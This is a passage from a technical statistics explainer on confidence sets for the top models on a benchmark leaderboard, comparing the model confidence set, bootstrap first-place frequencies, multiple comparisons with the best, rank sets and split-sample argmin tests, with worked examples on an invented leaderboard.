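A three-model example shows how the data can affect both the path and the error rate. Models A and B share the highest true score, 71%, and C trails them by one standard error. The procedure uses the range statistic, with critical values of 2.34 for three models and 1.96 for two. If the errors are normal and all differences have the same standard error, numerical integration gives the following probabilities for the first round. They are the same for any number of items as long as C stays one standard error behind.

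| First round | Share of draws | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The test does not reject equality | 83.8% | The procedure reports {A, B, C} |
| The procedure removes C | 14.9% | It tests {A, B} |
| The procedure removes A or B | 1.3% | It tests C against the remaining best model |

With a large fixed gap, the procedure would almost always remove C first and then test {A, B}. Here it usually stops after the first test, and occasionally it removes one of the best models while C remains. If it removes B first, the next test compares A with C, so the procedure never tests the tied models, A and B, on their own.

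The second round shows why a limit for a fixed set does not carry over to a set chosen using the data. A 5%-level test of A against B rejects equality in 5% of all draws, but in about 12% of the draws in which the procedure removes C and goes on to test {A, B}. The procedure usually reaches {A, B} because A or B scored unusually well, which made C look bad enough to remove. The same lucky score also widens the gap between A and B.

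Coverage stays above 95% despite this higher rate because the procedure reaches {A, B} in only 14.9% of draws. It removes A or B at that stage in 1.8% of all draws. Together with the 1.3% from the first round, the total error is 3.1%, so the confidence set contains both best models in 96.9% of draws. Adding the separate limits for the two sets would have given 1.3% + 5% = 6.3%, which is too high to prove 95% coverage. The actual error is smaller because, in most of the draws where a test of {A, B} would reject, the procedure does not reach that test.

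### How cautious critical values help

The procedure computes each critical value as if all the models still in the set were equally good. This makes it less likely to remove a best model while weaker ones remain. In the example, if C were also tied for first place, the first test would reject equality in 5% of draws. By symmetry, the procedure would remove A or B in two-thirds of those, or 3.3% of all draws. Because C is actually worse, the figure falls to 1.3%, since the procedure now removes a best model only if it finishes well behind another model and also behind C.

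The procedure is even less likely to exclude a sole leader. If A is the only best model and B and C both trail it by one standard error, the procedure still reports all three in about 84% of draws and excludes A in at most about 0.3%. Coverage is far above 95%, but the procedure can rarely identify the leader.

With three models and only one best, A, the total probability of dropping A is at most 5% whatever the gaps are, provided the normal approximation is accurate. The procedure drops A only if the t statistic for A's deficit against B or against C exceeds 1.96, the lowest critical value it ever uses. Because A is at least as good as both, each of these events has a probability of at most 2.5%. This bound covers every sequence of tests, including those in which the next test depends on the data.

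The argument becomes too weak to be useful with more models. For a leader with 12 rivals, the same sum gives an upper limit of 12 × 2.5%, or 30%, but the calculation gives no reason to think that the procedure comes near this limit. The sum counts all 12 rivals as if each could be compared with the leader alone at the lowest threshold, but in any one draw at most one of them is.

The lack of a uniform guarantee therefore does not show that the sets undercover. The artificial procedure that lost A in 15% of draws had a test and an elimination rule designed so that their errors fell in different draws, and the range statistic behaves differently. Kim and Ramdas object to the proof, but they describe the sets as very wide in practice, as one would expect from a cautious procedure.

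Near ties also have little effect on the critical value for any one fixed set, because recentring makes it depend mainly on the variances and correlations of the score differences. Nearly identical models are a separate problem. If two versions of a model disagree on only a handful of items, the difference between their scores has almost no variance and the normal approximation is poor. A uniform theorem would have to exclude such pairs or treat them separately.

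### Routes to a complete proof

A general result on sequential testing shows what a proof for the original procedure would need. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives two conditions under which a step-by-step procedure keeps its family-wise error rate at the stated level. The first is that the chance of a false rejection is at most α in the critical case, where the procedure has rejected every false hypothesis and no true one. The second, monotonicity, ensures that a procedure that makes no false rejection in the critical case also makes none at earlier stages.

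For the model confidence set, each hypothesis states that a given model is among the best, and the critical case is a set containing exactly M*. The test on M* has an error rate of about 5%, so the first condition holds approximately. But monotonicity fails. If A is the only best model, the critical case is {A}, where the procedure has nothing left to test and so cannot make an error. It can still make one earlier, by removing A from {A, B} when B gets a lucky score. A proof would have to control such errors another way.

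The closure method does not depend on the path. To remove a model, the analyst must reject every hypothesis that counts it among the best, alone or with others. If the model belongs to the true set M*, one of those hypotheses is that the best models are exactly those in M*. That hypothesis is true and does not depend on the data, so a valid 5% test rejects it in at most 5% of draws, whatever happens in the other tests. The model confidence set procedure tests only the sets along one path and may never test M*.

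Coherency does not fill this gap, although some later work treats it as sufficient. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025), which applies the procedure separately to different states of a time series, compares coherency with the closure method and concludes that the procedure controls the family-wise error rate in each state. But closure requires a rejection for every relevant set, while coherency only connects the test and the elimination rule for one set. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023), which uses the procedure to compare economic models of how firms behave, claims only that the coverage holds in large samples.

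Arnold, Ziegel and colleagues call the original method a powerful solution, and the limitations they discuss do not include the step that Kim and Ramdas criticise. Arnold's group uses the closure method to control errors across models in its own sequential sets, so its proof does not rely on that step.

The original procedure also gives the joint limit that Theorem 2 needs if the analyst keeps the first-round critical value, 2.57 for four models, instead of lowering it after each elimination. The procedure can then lose a best model only if that model's t against some competitor exceeds 2.57. Since the best model's true score is at least as high as the competitor's, subtracting the true gap can only increase this t. So in every draw that loses a best model, at least one pair has a t above 2.57 after the true gaps are removed. By the definition of the critical value, this happens in only 5%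 of draws. The procedure therefore loses a best model in at most 5% of draws, whatever the order of elimination or the size of the true gaps.

This version still requires an accurate first critical value, but not large gaps. The remaining uncertainty about the original procedure comes from lowering the threshold after each elimination. With four models, the threshold drops from 2.57 to 2.34 and then to 1.96. If it stayed at 2.57, the top group on the invented leaderboard would still be {A, B, C}, but C would also remain in the top group in the variant where it passed only 336 items.

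## Why first-place frequency in bootstrap resamples is not a confidence level

The model confidence set uses bootstrap resamples to estimate how large a gap luck can produce between equally good models. A simpler method counts how often each model comes first in the resamples. Dropping every model that comes first in fewer than 5% of them does not necessarily leave a 95% confidence set, even though these frequencies look like probabilities of being the best.

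On the invented leaderboard, a normal approximation with the paired standard error of 2.0 points gives the following frequencies.

| Model | Score | First-place frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0% | 53% |
| B | 71.4% | 32% |
| C | 70.6% | 15% |
| D | 66.0% | Less than 0.1% |

### From frequencies to a top group

An analyst can turn these numbers into a reported top group in several ways:

- Threshold rule: keep every model that comes first in at least 5% of the resamples.
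- Cumulative rule: add models in order of frequency until their total reaches 95%.
- Rank-interval rule: record each model's rank in every resample, cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of those ranks, and keep the models whose remaining interval starts at rank 1.

All three rules select {A, B, C}, which is also the model confidence set. The cumulative rule includes C because A and B together come first in only 85% of the resamples. The rank-interval rule keeps any model that comes first in at least 2.5% of them.

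The organisers of the DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical prediction contests, compare each team only with the top scorer. They told a participant that they bootstrap the submissions and compute a Bayes factor for each team, which is the number of resamples in which the top scorer does better divided by the number in which the other team does. They treat a team as tied if its factor is 3 or less, which means it beat the top scorer in at least a quarter of the resamples.

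The model confidence set procedure recentres the resamples to imitate equally good models, but none of these rules do. A leads B by 0.6 points in the data, so A's lead in the resamples varies around 0.6, as if that were the true gap. Recentring would make the frequencies useless, because models with similar errors would then come first equally often regardless of their scores. But the observed gaps are partly due to chance, and without recentring, the resamples reproduce that part too.

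### Two tied models

With two models, the effect of that luck has an exact form. Let g be A's observed lead over B and s its standard error. In the resamples, the lead is approximately normal with mean g and standard deviation s, so

A's first-place frequency ≈ Φ(g/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. A lead of 1.645 standard errors gives A a frequency of 95%, and a deficit of the same size gives it 5%.

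Now suppose that the models are exactly tied. The observed lead is then pure luck, and g/s itself follows a standard normal distribution. For any u between 0 and 1,

P(A's frequency ≤ u) = P(g/s ≤ Φ⁻¹(u)) = u.

A's frequency is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is as likely to fall below 5% as between 45% and 50%, even though the models are equally good. *Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) derives this result for any yes/no decision that an analyst averages over resamples when the truth lies exactly at the decision's threshold. Here the decision is whether A is ahead. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) finds the same limiting distribution for the Bayesian probability of one of two equally good statistical models, averaged over resamples.

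The threshold rule drops A when A's first-place frequency is below 5% and drops B when A's frequency is above 95%. Each of these happens in 5% of draws, and they never happen in the same draw. The rule therefore keeps each best model 95% of the time but keeps both only 90% of the time. The other rules differ only in where they set the cut-off.

| Rule | Lowest frequency that keeps a model | Chance of keeping both tied models |
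|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 5% | 90% |
| Cumulative total of 95% | Just above 5% | 90% |
| 95% rank interval | 2.5% | 95% |
| 80% rank interval | 10% | 80% |
| Bayes factor of at most 3 | 25% | 50% |

With two models, the problem is easy to fix because A's first-place frequency is a valid one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that A is at least as good as B. A cut-off of 2.5% gives the usual test at 1.96 standard errors, which the model confidence set also uses when two models remain.

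### Larger ties

First-place frequencies sum to 100% across models, so at most 20 models can reach 5%. If 40 models are tied for first place, the threshold rule drops at least 20 of them in every draw, so its coverage of M* is zero. Adding items or running more resamples does not change this. The model confidence set, with an accurate critical value, would keep all 40 in about 95% of draws.

The rule also fails the weaker guarantee for a given best model. Averaged over the 40 tied models, a best model stays in the group in at most half of the draws. If the models have similar errors but one is instead ahead by a ten-thousandth of a point, that sole best model has almost the same chance of being dropped.

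The cumulative rule can keep many more models, up to 38 of the 40 if their frequencies are equal, but it can't keep them all. Among 20 or more tied models, the lowest frequency is at most 5%, so the others reach 95% without that model and the rule leaves it out. Lowering the frequency threshold only raises the number of tied models at which coverage becomes zero. At most 40 models can meet a 2.5% threshold, and at most 100 can meet a 1% threshold.

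The threshold rule can also wrongly drop a model from a smaller tie. Suppose five models are tied and their errors are independent. Four score exactly their true score, and the fifth scores one standard error too low. The fifth model trails each rival by only 0.7 paired standard errors, which is very weak evidence that it is worse. But it has to beat all four rivals in the same resample to come first, so its first-place frequency is 4.7% and the threshold rule drops it.

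First-place frequencies are not calibrated as p-values. *Selective inference after feature selection via multiscale bootstrap* (2019) requires a p-value to be approximately uniform when the truth lies on the boundary of the hypothesis, and warns that the raw bootstrap probability is often seriously biased by this standard. A uniform p-value averages 50%, but first-place frequencies among K tied models average 1/K, which is 20% for five models and 2.5% for 40. Treating these frequencies as p-values therefore makes the best models look worse than the data justify.

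The bias comes from the shape of the hypothesis "A is among the best". With two models, its boundary is a straight line, on which the two true scores are equal. With three, the hypothesis is a wedge, and its sharp edge is the three-way tie. Some corrections repeat the bootstrap at several resample sizes and extrapolate, but *Approximately unbiased tests of regions using multistep-multiscale bootstrap resampling* notes that non-smooth boundaries can cause serious difficulty. *Frequentist and Bayesian measures of confidence via multiscale bootstrap* (2008) cites an older result that no unbiased test exists for cone-shaped hypotheses. An unbiased 5% test would reject the hypothesis at most 5% of the time whenever A is among the best and at least 5% of the time whenever it is not. So a valid rule for many models must sometimes be overcautious.

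Near-duplicate entries split the wins, which makes the frequencies even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer enters the same model under 21 names, with identical results on every item, and it leads every other model by ten points. If the analyst divides tied wins equally, each entry gets 4.8% of the wins. The threshold rule then leaves the group empty, despite very strong evidence for these entries.

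On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues report first-place frequencies of 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% for the top three entries, which leaves 14.1% for the other 170. At most two of those 170 could reach 5%, so a 5% threshold would keep no more than five entries, compared with the 13 in their reported leading tier.

### Why more items do not settle the frequencies

The ordinary bootstrap works well for an average score. Its resamples vary around the observed score instead of the true one, but this does little harm because the size and shape of the variation hardly depend on the centre. Ranks are more sensitive to the centre, because a model's rank jumps when its score passes another model's. If two models have equal true scores but their observed scores differ by one standard error of the gap, the higher-scoring model comes first in 84% of resamples instead of 50%.

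A larger benchmark doesn't remove this error. The chance lead g between two tied models shrinks at the same rate as its standard error s, so the first-place frequency is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Running more resamples doesn't help either, because it only estimates the same misleading frequency more precisely.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that for any fixed number of competitors, the bootstrap distribution of a rank does not converge to the correct distribution when some competitors are tied or nearly tied. Even as the sample grows, the bootstrap distribution continues to depend on chance variation in the original data.

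They illustrate the effect with five tied competitors, where the first scores one standard error too high and the others score exactly their true values. The bootstrap places the first competitor too high, giving it an average rank of 1.95 in the resamples when the correct average is 3. It also makes that competitor's position look too certain, because the variance of its rank is 1.4 when it should be 2.

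If every competitor has a different true score and the gaps stay fixed, the ordinary bootstrap recovers the true ranking in large samples. Hall and Miller show that even with ties, it finds the correct range of possible ranks in large samples. For example, five tied leaders share ranks 1 to 5, and each one takes every one of those ranks in some resamples. But a 95% interval cuts off the least frequent ranks at both ends, and the frequencies that determine the cut are unreliable.

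One published method tries to correct such intervals by widening them until they jointly contain all the observed ranks in 95% of resamples. But the intervals should cover the true ranks, and the observed ranks are affected by the same chance errors as the resamples. Al Mohamad and colleagues found in simulations that coverage fell far below the nominal level among nearly equal competitors, and they advise against using bootstrap methods for ranks at all.

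### Drawing fewer items

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m of the n items in each resample. A smaller resample is noisier, so the random variation within it can outweigh the lucky gap in the full data. For two models,

A's first-place frequency ≈ Φ(√(m/n) × g/s),

where s is still the standard error for all n items. If m grows with n but m/n shrinks towards zero, the frequency of each of two tied models approaches 50%, its correct value. A fixed real gap still shows up, because it eventually exceeds the noise even in the smaller resamples.

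Hall and Miller prove that the method gives consistent rank frequencies when competitors' data are independent and their true scores stay fixed. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for models that answer the same items, however correlated their results are. The models' rank frequencies approach the probabilities of each rank on a fresh benchmark.

The choice of m involves a trade-off, as a two-model calculation for 500 items shows.

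| Items per resample | Chance that a 5% threshold keeps both tied models | Frequency of a model that trails by three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 268 | 97.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 9.0% |

The middle row uses Xu and colleagues' default, m = n^0.9. In their simulation of two models with a true gap of ten points, the better model's average frequency was 96.9% with this default and 80.8% with m = n^0.6, which is 41 items. They know of no universally applicable method with theoretical guarantees for choosing the exponent. Huggins and Miller recommend n^0.95 in most cases (366 items per resample on a 500-item benchmark) and n^0.75 when the statistical models fit badly (105 items).

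Hall and Miller instead choose the resample size, m, by matching the bootstrap's ranking probabilities to estimates of the real ones. For a ranking of 75 schools in New South Wales, they set m to 35.5% of the number of exam results from each school. The resulting rank intervals were 58% longer on average than those from the ordinary bootstrap.

Near ties remain a problem for the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Hall and Miller's proof requires every gap to be either much larger than 1/√m or much smaller than 1/√n. If A's true lead stays at one standard error as the benchmark grows, A would finish ahead on 84% of fresh benchmarks, but its m-out-of-n frequency approaches 50%, as it would in an exact tie.

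Even if first-place frequencies were estimated perfectly, keeping every model above a 5% threshold would not reliably produce a 95% confidence set. When K models are tied and have similar errors and correlations, the correct frequency for each is 1/K. The threshold therefore keeps all the models in a 19-way tie, where each has a frequency of 5.3%, but drops all of them in a 21-way tie, where each has 4.8%. Coverage approaches 100% with 19 tied models and zero with 21, rather than the nominal 95%.

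Rank intervals have the same weakness. If 100 models are tied, each is equally likely to finish in any position on a fresh benchmark, so the correct central 95% interval for each model's observed rank runs from 3 to 98. This interval excludes rank 1, even though every model is tied for best. Hall and Miller call such intervals prediction intervals because they concern the rank a model will obtain, not its true rank.

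Xu and colleagues avoid this particular failure by grouping models whose rank intervals share any rank. All 100 intervals contain rank 50, so all 100 models fall in one tier. Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of recovering the true tiers approaches 100% as the benchmark grows, if all models are either exactly tied or separated by fixed gaps. This result applies to very large benchmarks, and the 80% level of the rank intervals is not the probability that the leading tier contains all the best models.

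A first-place frequency estimates how often a model would win, but a confidence set has to include every model whose results are compatible with being the best. If 100 models are equally good, each is one of the best even though it rarely wins. To decide whether to keep a model in the set, the analyst has to compare its deficit with the deficits that chance would produce among equally good models, which can be estimated with the recentred bootstrap.

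### A parallel failure in variable selection

Statisticians have already studied a confidence set built from bootstrap selection frequencies in regression, where a "model" is a set of variables used to predict an outcome. "Model Confidence Bounds for Variable Selection", a 2018 paper, applies a variable selection method to many resamples. It then reports a smaller and a larger set of variables such that the selected set lies between them in, say, 90% of the resamples. The paper proves that the correct set lies between the two bounds with at least the nominal probability in large samples.

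Leeb, Pötscher and Kivaranovic (2018), in *Discussion on "Model Confidence Bounds for Variable Selection"*, show that this theorem is misleading. Their Proposition 1 uses the theorem's assumptions, under which the selection method finds the correct variables with probability approaching 100% and the resamples agree with its choice. Both bounds then coincide with the selected set, so coverage approaches 100% whatever level the user asked for, and the interval adds no information to the selection.

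Proposition 2 shows that worst-case coverage approaches zero as the sample size n grows. The proof starts with a variable whose true coefficient is zero, so the procedure almost always leaves it out. It then changes the coefficient to a small constant divided by √n. The data look almost the same, so the procedure still leaves the variable out, even though it now belongs in the correct set.

Leeb and colleagues also ran simulations with 300 observations and 15 candidate variables, six of which affected the outcome. They varied the sixth variable's coefficient over eight values and generated 200 datasets for each. The nominal level was 90%, and the table gives the lowest coverage across the eight values.

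| Selection method | Lowest simulated coverage |
|---|---|
| BIC | 45% |
| SCAD | 16% |
| AIC | 92% |
| Lasso | 94% |

AIC and BIC penalise each extra variable, and BIC's penalty is heavier in large samples. SCAD and the lasso shrink small coefficients and can set them to zero. With other coefficients, coverage under BIC fell as low as 6%. AIC and the lasso did well, but this is not a guarantee, since a wider search might have found worse cases.

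The zero in Proposition 2 does not carry over directly to leaderboards. The proof requires a selection method that finds the correct answer almost every time, even when a coefficient is exactly zero. Picking the top scorer doesn't meet this condition, because two exactly tied models are equally likely to come out ahead however many items there are. With two models, the 5% threshold therefore gives at least 90% coverage, apart from errors in the normal approximation. On a leaderboard, coverage instead reaches zero when enough models are tied.

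Proposition 1 applies more directly. If one model leads by a fixed gap, its first-place frequency approaches 100% as the benchmark grows, and the threshold and cumulative rules select only that model. As with Theorem 1, a coverage proof that assumes fixed gaps would give little assurance about a leaderboard where many models have similar scores.

### Frequencies as measures of stability

The best defence of first-place frequencies is that they describe how firmly the data support a ranking, even though they don't guarantee coverage. A leaderboard that names only the top scorer doesn't show whether a few different items would have changed the winner. On the invented leaderboard, A came first in only 53% of resamples, which makes it clear that they could have.

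Averaging over resamples also makes the summary vary less from one dataset to another. If two models are truly tied, A leads in half of all datasets, so an indicator that is 1 when A leads and 0 otherwise has variance 1/4. A's first-place frequency is uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12, so Bühlmann and Yu's averaging reduces the variance by a factor of three. Huggins and Miller find a larger benefit in Bayesian model selection, where the usual method can assign almost all the probability to the wrong model. When the better of two models has a true advantage of two standard errors, the usual method does this in about one in 50 datasets. After averaging over resamples, the better model's probability falls below 10% in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets.

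Used this way, the frequencies can also be checked as forecasts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts with an AI judge. They used the Brier score to test how well it predicted which model in a pair ranks higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. Lower is better, and Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for two older benchmarks and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. This tests agreement with another ranking, which is a reasonable standard for a forecast but doesn't measure coverage.

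The ordinary frequency still overstates how well a lead would replicate. Suppose A beats B in 95% of the resamples, which corresponds to an observed lead of 1.645 standard errors. Sampling error in both the original and a fresh benchmark separates the new lead from the observed one, so the new lead's spread around the observed lead is √2 times the spread across resamples. If nothing else is known about the true gap, the chance that A leads again is about 88%.

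The 95% is easier to defend as the probability that A is truly the better model. With a flat prior, which treats every combination of true scores as equally plausible in advance, the Bayesian posterior distribution of the true scores is approximately the bootstrap distribution. First-place frequencies then approximate each model's probability of being the best, and the cumulative rule gives a 95% Bayesian credible set. But under a flat prior, exact ties have probability zero and large gaps are far more plausible than small ones. That is a poor assumption for a leaderboard whose top entries are often variants of the same few models, and the 95% holds only on average over that prior.

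## Procedures designed to keep coverage when models are nearly tied

The simplest rule whose error rate holds for both small and large gaps between models uses the same critical value for every pair. Other methods produce smaller confidence sets, mostly because they guarantee only that each best model is likely to be kept, not that all of them are likely to be kept together.

### One critical value for every pair

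Let xⱼ be model j's observed score, θⱼ its true score and sⱼₖ the paired standard error of the difference between models j and k. The largest error in any comparison on the leaderboard, in standard errors, is

T = max over all ordered pairs (j, k) of [(xₖ − xⱼ) − (θₖ − θⱼ)] / sⱼₖ.

Let c be the 95th percentile of T, estimated with the recentred bootstrap. The rule removes model j only if another model k leads it by more than c standard errors, that is, if (xₖ − xⱼ)/sⱼₖ > c.

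The proof uses the same argument that justifies keeping the model confidence set's first critical value at every step. If j is a best model, θₖ − θⱼ is never positive, so another model k can lead j by more than c standard errors only if T exceeds c. T exceeds c in at most 5% of draws, so the group contains all of M* in at least 95%. T covers every pair in both directions, so the limit is the same whether A, B or C scores highest.

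On the invented leaderboard, c is 2.57, the first-round critical value of the model confidence set. The paired standard error is 2.0 points, so a model leaves the group only if it trails another model by more than 5.1 points. D trails A by 6.0 points and leaves, while B and C stay.

When standard errors differ, a rival other than the leader can remove a model. Suppose model E trails the leader by four points with a standard error of 2.0, and trails its newer version by three points with a standard error of 1.0. These deficits are two and three standard errors, respectively, so with c = 2.57 only the newer version removes E. The top group can therefore omit a model that scored higher than one of its members.

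The only approximation is in the threshold c. Mogstad and colleagues cite conditions under which simultaneous bootstrap intervals for differences between averages have uniform coverage over a large class of distributions, including near ties. The theorems for the model confidence set do not provide this guarantee. The threshold is also no higher than necessary, because when all the models are tied, the rule keeps them all exactly when T is at most c, which happens in 95% of draws.

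The drawback is that the threshold depends on the full list of entrants. With ten models, it is 3.16 standard errors, or 6.3 points. D therefore stays in the set even if the six extra models score around 40%, whereas the model confidence set would drop it.

### Multiple comparisons with the best

The statistician Jason Hsu developed multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) in the early 1980s. MCB estimates how far each model is from the best of the others. It can use a lower threshold because it protects one best model at a time from being wrongly excluded.

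The procedure excludes a given best model, b, only if chance gives some rival too large a lead over it. On a four-model leaderboard, that involves three comparisons, whereas T covers all six pairs in both directions. For normal errors with equal standard errors, tables of Dunnett's one-sided test, which compares several groups with one reference group, give a critical value of 2.06. This value is the same for every candidate, so the analyst doesn't need to know which model is b.

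MCB therefore removes a model that trails the best of the others by more than 4.1 points. It also reports an interval for each model's gap to the best of the others. C's interval runs from 5.5 points behind to 2.7 points ahead. D's runs from 10.1 points behind to level, because the method never sets the upper end of an interval below zero.

The lower threshold leads to smaller groups. If C had passed only 336 items, it would trail A by 4.8 points, and MCB would remove it but the all-pairs rule would not. With ten models, MCB's critical value is 2.42, which corresponds to 4.8 points, so MCB still removes D.

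MCB does not guarantee keeping all the best models at once. In a four-way tie, each model stays in the set in 95% of draws, but all four stay in only about 83%, by numerical integration. The intervals are still correct when the set omits a tied model, because an interval that ends at zero allows for a tie.

### Rank sets and the first-place set

Mogstad and colleagues use simultaneous intervals for the differences to build rank sets. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. They illustrate this with five areas of the United States ranked by how far children from poor families rise in income. Trenton ranks third, with one area significantly above it and one significantly below, so its rank set is {2, 3, 4}.

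The first-place set contains every model whose rank set includes 1, meaning every model that has no significantly better rival. The single critical value produces the same top group, so the set contains all of M* with the stated probability. In the five-area example, the 95% set for first place contains only Linton. The set for the two best areas contains four areas because several scores below Linton's are close together.

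The R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements the method with a shortcut that replaces resampling of the items. It estimates the covariance of the models' errors, draws random errors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and takes the 95th percentile of the largest standardized difference. The scores do not have to be independent, so the models can be scored on the same items.

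Mogstad and colleagues also lower the critical value in steps. For a first-place set, the analyst tests claims of the form "model k is no better than model j". Four models give 12 such claims. In the first round, the analyst rejects the claims that A is no better than D and that B is no better than D. Recomputing the critical value from the remaining ten claims lowers it only slightly, from 2.57 to about 2.5.

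This method discards claims, while the model confidence set discards whole models. Until the method mistakenly discards a true claim, every true claim is still on the list, so the current critical value is at least as high as the one for the true claims alone. The first mistake can therefore happen only if the largest error among the true claims exceeds a limit that doesn't depend on which claims were discarded earlier, and this happens in at most 5% of draws. The method thus satisfies the monotonicity condition that the model confidence set fails.

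Because the threshold falls more slowly, C stays in the example where it passed 336 items, since its t of 2.4 is below the threshold of 2.5. The model confidence set procedure lowers the threshold to 2.34 and removes C. For two-sided rank sets, the steps must also control the chance of getting the direction of a difference wrong, because such an error would change the rank count.

The shape of the joint confidence region affects the size of rank sets. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) combines a small set of human judgments with a large set of judgments by an AI model to form an ellipsoid. In large samples, this ellipsoid contains all the models' true win rates with 95% probability. Two models share a possible rank if the ellipsoid includes a point where their win rates are equal.

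An ellipsoid also covers weighted combinations of scores that aren't used in ranking, and Mogstad and colleagues warn that such regions are too cautious. With four models, the ellipsoid's threshold for a pair is the square root of the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, or 3.08 standard errors, and with ten models it is 4.28. On the invented leaderboard, a deficit of 3.0 standard errors would no longer be enough to remove D.

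### Testing each model against an estimated best rival

A model is among the best exactly when it is at least as good as its strongest rival. If the analyst knew which rival that was, a single one-sided test at 1.645 standard errors would decide whether to keep the model. But the highest rival score is partly due to luck, so using it in the test makes the model look weaker than it is. Research on discrete argmin inference deals with this problem. "Argmin" refers to the options with the lowest expected loss, which on a leaderboard are the best models.

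Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, compare each model with a weighted blend of its rivals:

1. Leave out one item and compute every rival's average loss on the rest.
2. Give each rival a weight proportional to exp(−λ × average loss), so that better rivals count for more.
3. On the omitted item, subtract the weighted average of the rivals' losses from the tested model's loss.
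4. Repeat for every item, and remove the model if the average difference is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero.

The weights applied to each item are computed without using that item. Leaving the item out isn't enough if the analyst picks a single rival, because changing one item can switch the choice to a different model. In a simulation with 50 tied options and 100 observations, Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting statistic did not follow a normal distribution. If the analyst instead uses a weighted blend of rivals, changing one item alters the comparison only slightly.

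A larger λ puts more weight on the strongest rivals, which makes weak models easier to exclude but the blend less stable. The theory requires λ to grow more slowly than √n, which is about 22 for 500 items. With λ = 20 on the invented leaderboard, the blend for D gives 38% of the weight to A, 34% to B and 29% to C. The procedure excludes D, which trails this blend by about three standard errors, but keeps C, which is almost level with its own blend.

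In large samples, the method keeps each best model with at least 95% probability. This holds even with near ties, because no weighted average of rivals can have a higher true score than a best model. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded, as they are for pass/fail items, and that no model's scores are almost a linear combination of the others'. It leaves the choice of λ to the user, but the software can set λ by doubling a small starting value until an estimate of instability becomes too large. CRAN's *Package {argminCS}* documents the software, which takes a table of losses with one row per item and one column per model.

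Kim and Ramdas avoid this tuning by splitting the items into two halves. For each model, they use one half to pick the strongest rival and the other half to test whether that rival is better. A best model is at least as good as any rival, so a poor choice of rival can make a weak model harder to exclude but cannot make the test invalid.

The selection step has two versions. The plug-in version picks the rival with the highest score. The noise-adjusted version picks the rival with the largest lead measured in standard errors, which may be a closely related model with a smaller but more consistent lead.

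On the invented leaderboard, each half has 250 items, so the paired standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points and the threshold is 4.7 points. If the gaps are the same in both halves, D leaves the confidence set and the others stay. This threshold does not rise with the number of models. MCB's threshold is lower with four models (4.1 points) but slightly higher with ten (4.8 points).

Kim and Ramdas prove that the coverage for each best model is uniform over distributions, however fast the number of models grows with the number of items. They also show that the smallest deficit the test can reliably detect depends on what they call the confusion set, the rivals that are not much better than the tested model but could come first in the selection half by luck. With m such rivals, this deficit is roughly proportional to √(log m / n). No method with the same guarantee can improve on this rate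 by more than a constant factor.

The result depends on how the items happen to be split in half, so two analysts can get different groups from the same scores. Kim and Ramdas reduce this variation by averaging the test statistic over 10 or 50 splits, but averaging requires a separate resampling step to set the threshold. With 100 models and 1,000 observations, one split took less than 0.01 seconds and 10 splits took 5 to 11 seconds. The R package for the model confidence set took more than 10 minutes with 5,000 resamples.

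*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (Takatsu and Kuchibhotla, 2025) applies the same idea to any quantity that minimises an expected loss. It uses one part of the data to pick an apparent best candidate and the other part to compare every candidate with it. On a leaderboard, every model is therefore compared with the same selected model, whereas Kim and Ramdas choose a comparison model separately for each one.

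Their simplest set keeps only candidates that do at least as well as the champion in the second part. Let Δ be the champion's true deficit in standard errors. If the loss estimates are unbiased and the parts are independent, the chance of excluding a given best candidate is at most the average of 1/(1 + Δ²). This limit is useful when the champion is clearly not the best. If two models are tied for best and one becomes the champion, Δ is zero and the limit is 100%, and the set keeps the other model only about half the time.

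A leaderboard needs the version of Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's method that includes a margin for sampling error, such as 1.645 standard errors. This version aims to cover each best candidate separately, uniformly over distributions. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla acknowledge that splitting the data can make the sets larger than traditional ones. They suggest swapping the two parts and combining the results by majority vote to recover some of the lost precision.

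### Split samples that cover all the best models

Kim and Ramdas extend their test to cover all of M*. The one-step version divides the permitted error rate by the number of models, so with four models, each is tested at 1.25% instead of 5%. The chance of excluding any of the best models is then at most 5%, apart from errors in the normal approximation. On the invented leaderboard, the threshold rises from 4.7 to 6.3 points, and D stays in the set.

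Dividing by the total number of models is wasteful when most are clearly weak, since the procedure can make a mistake only on a best one. The two-step version estimates how many models are still plausible:

1. Run the split-sample test for every model within the second half of the data, at level 1/√n, where n is the number of items in that half.
2. Count the survivors, and divide 5% by that number.
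3. Test every model again on the full data at the resulting level.

The first step removes no models and only sets the level for the last step. If at least as many models survive as there are best models, the final level is strict enough to protect all of M*. The probability that too few survive approaches zero as the benchmark grows, provided that the number of tied best models is small compared with √n.

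For 500 items, n is 250 and the screening level is 6.3%. With three tied best models, a simple upper limit on the chance that screening drops at least one of them is 19%. Dropping one loosens the last test, though it does not remove that model from the final group. The theorem's large-sample conditions therefore only roughly describe a benchmark this size.

On the invented leaderboard, D narrowly passes the screening if it trails by 6.0 points in every part of the data, so the final test has the same 6.3-point threshold as the one-step version. Screening can help much more on a larger leaderboard. If it cuts 173 models to 20, the threshold falls from 9.7 to 7.9 points with the same standard errors.

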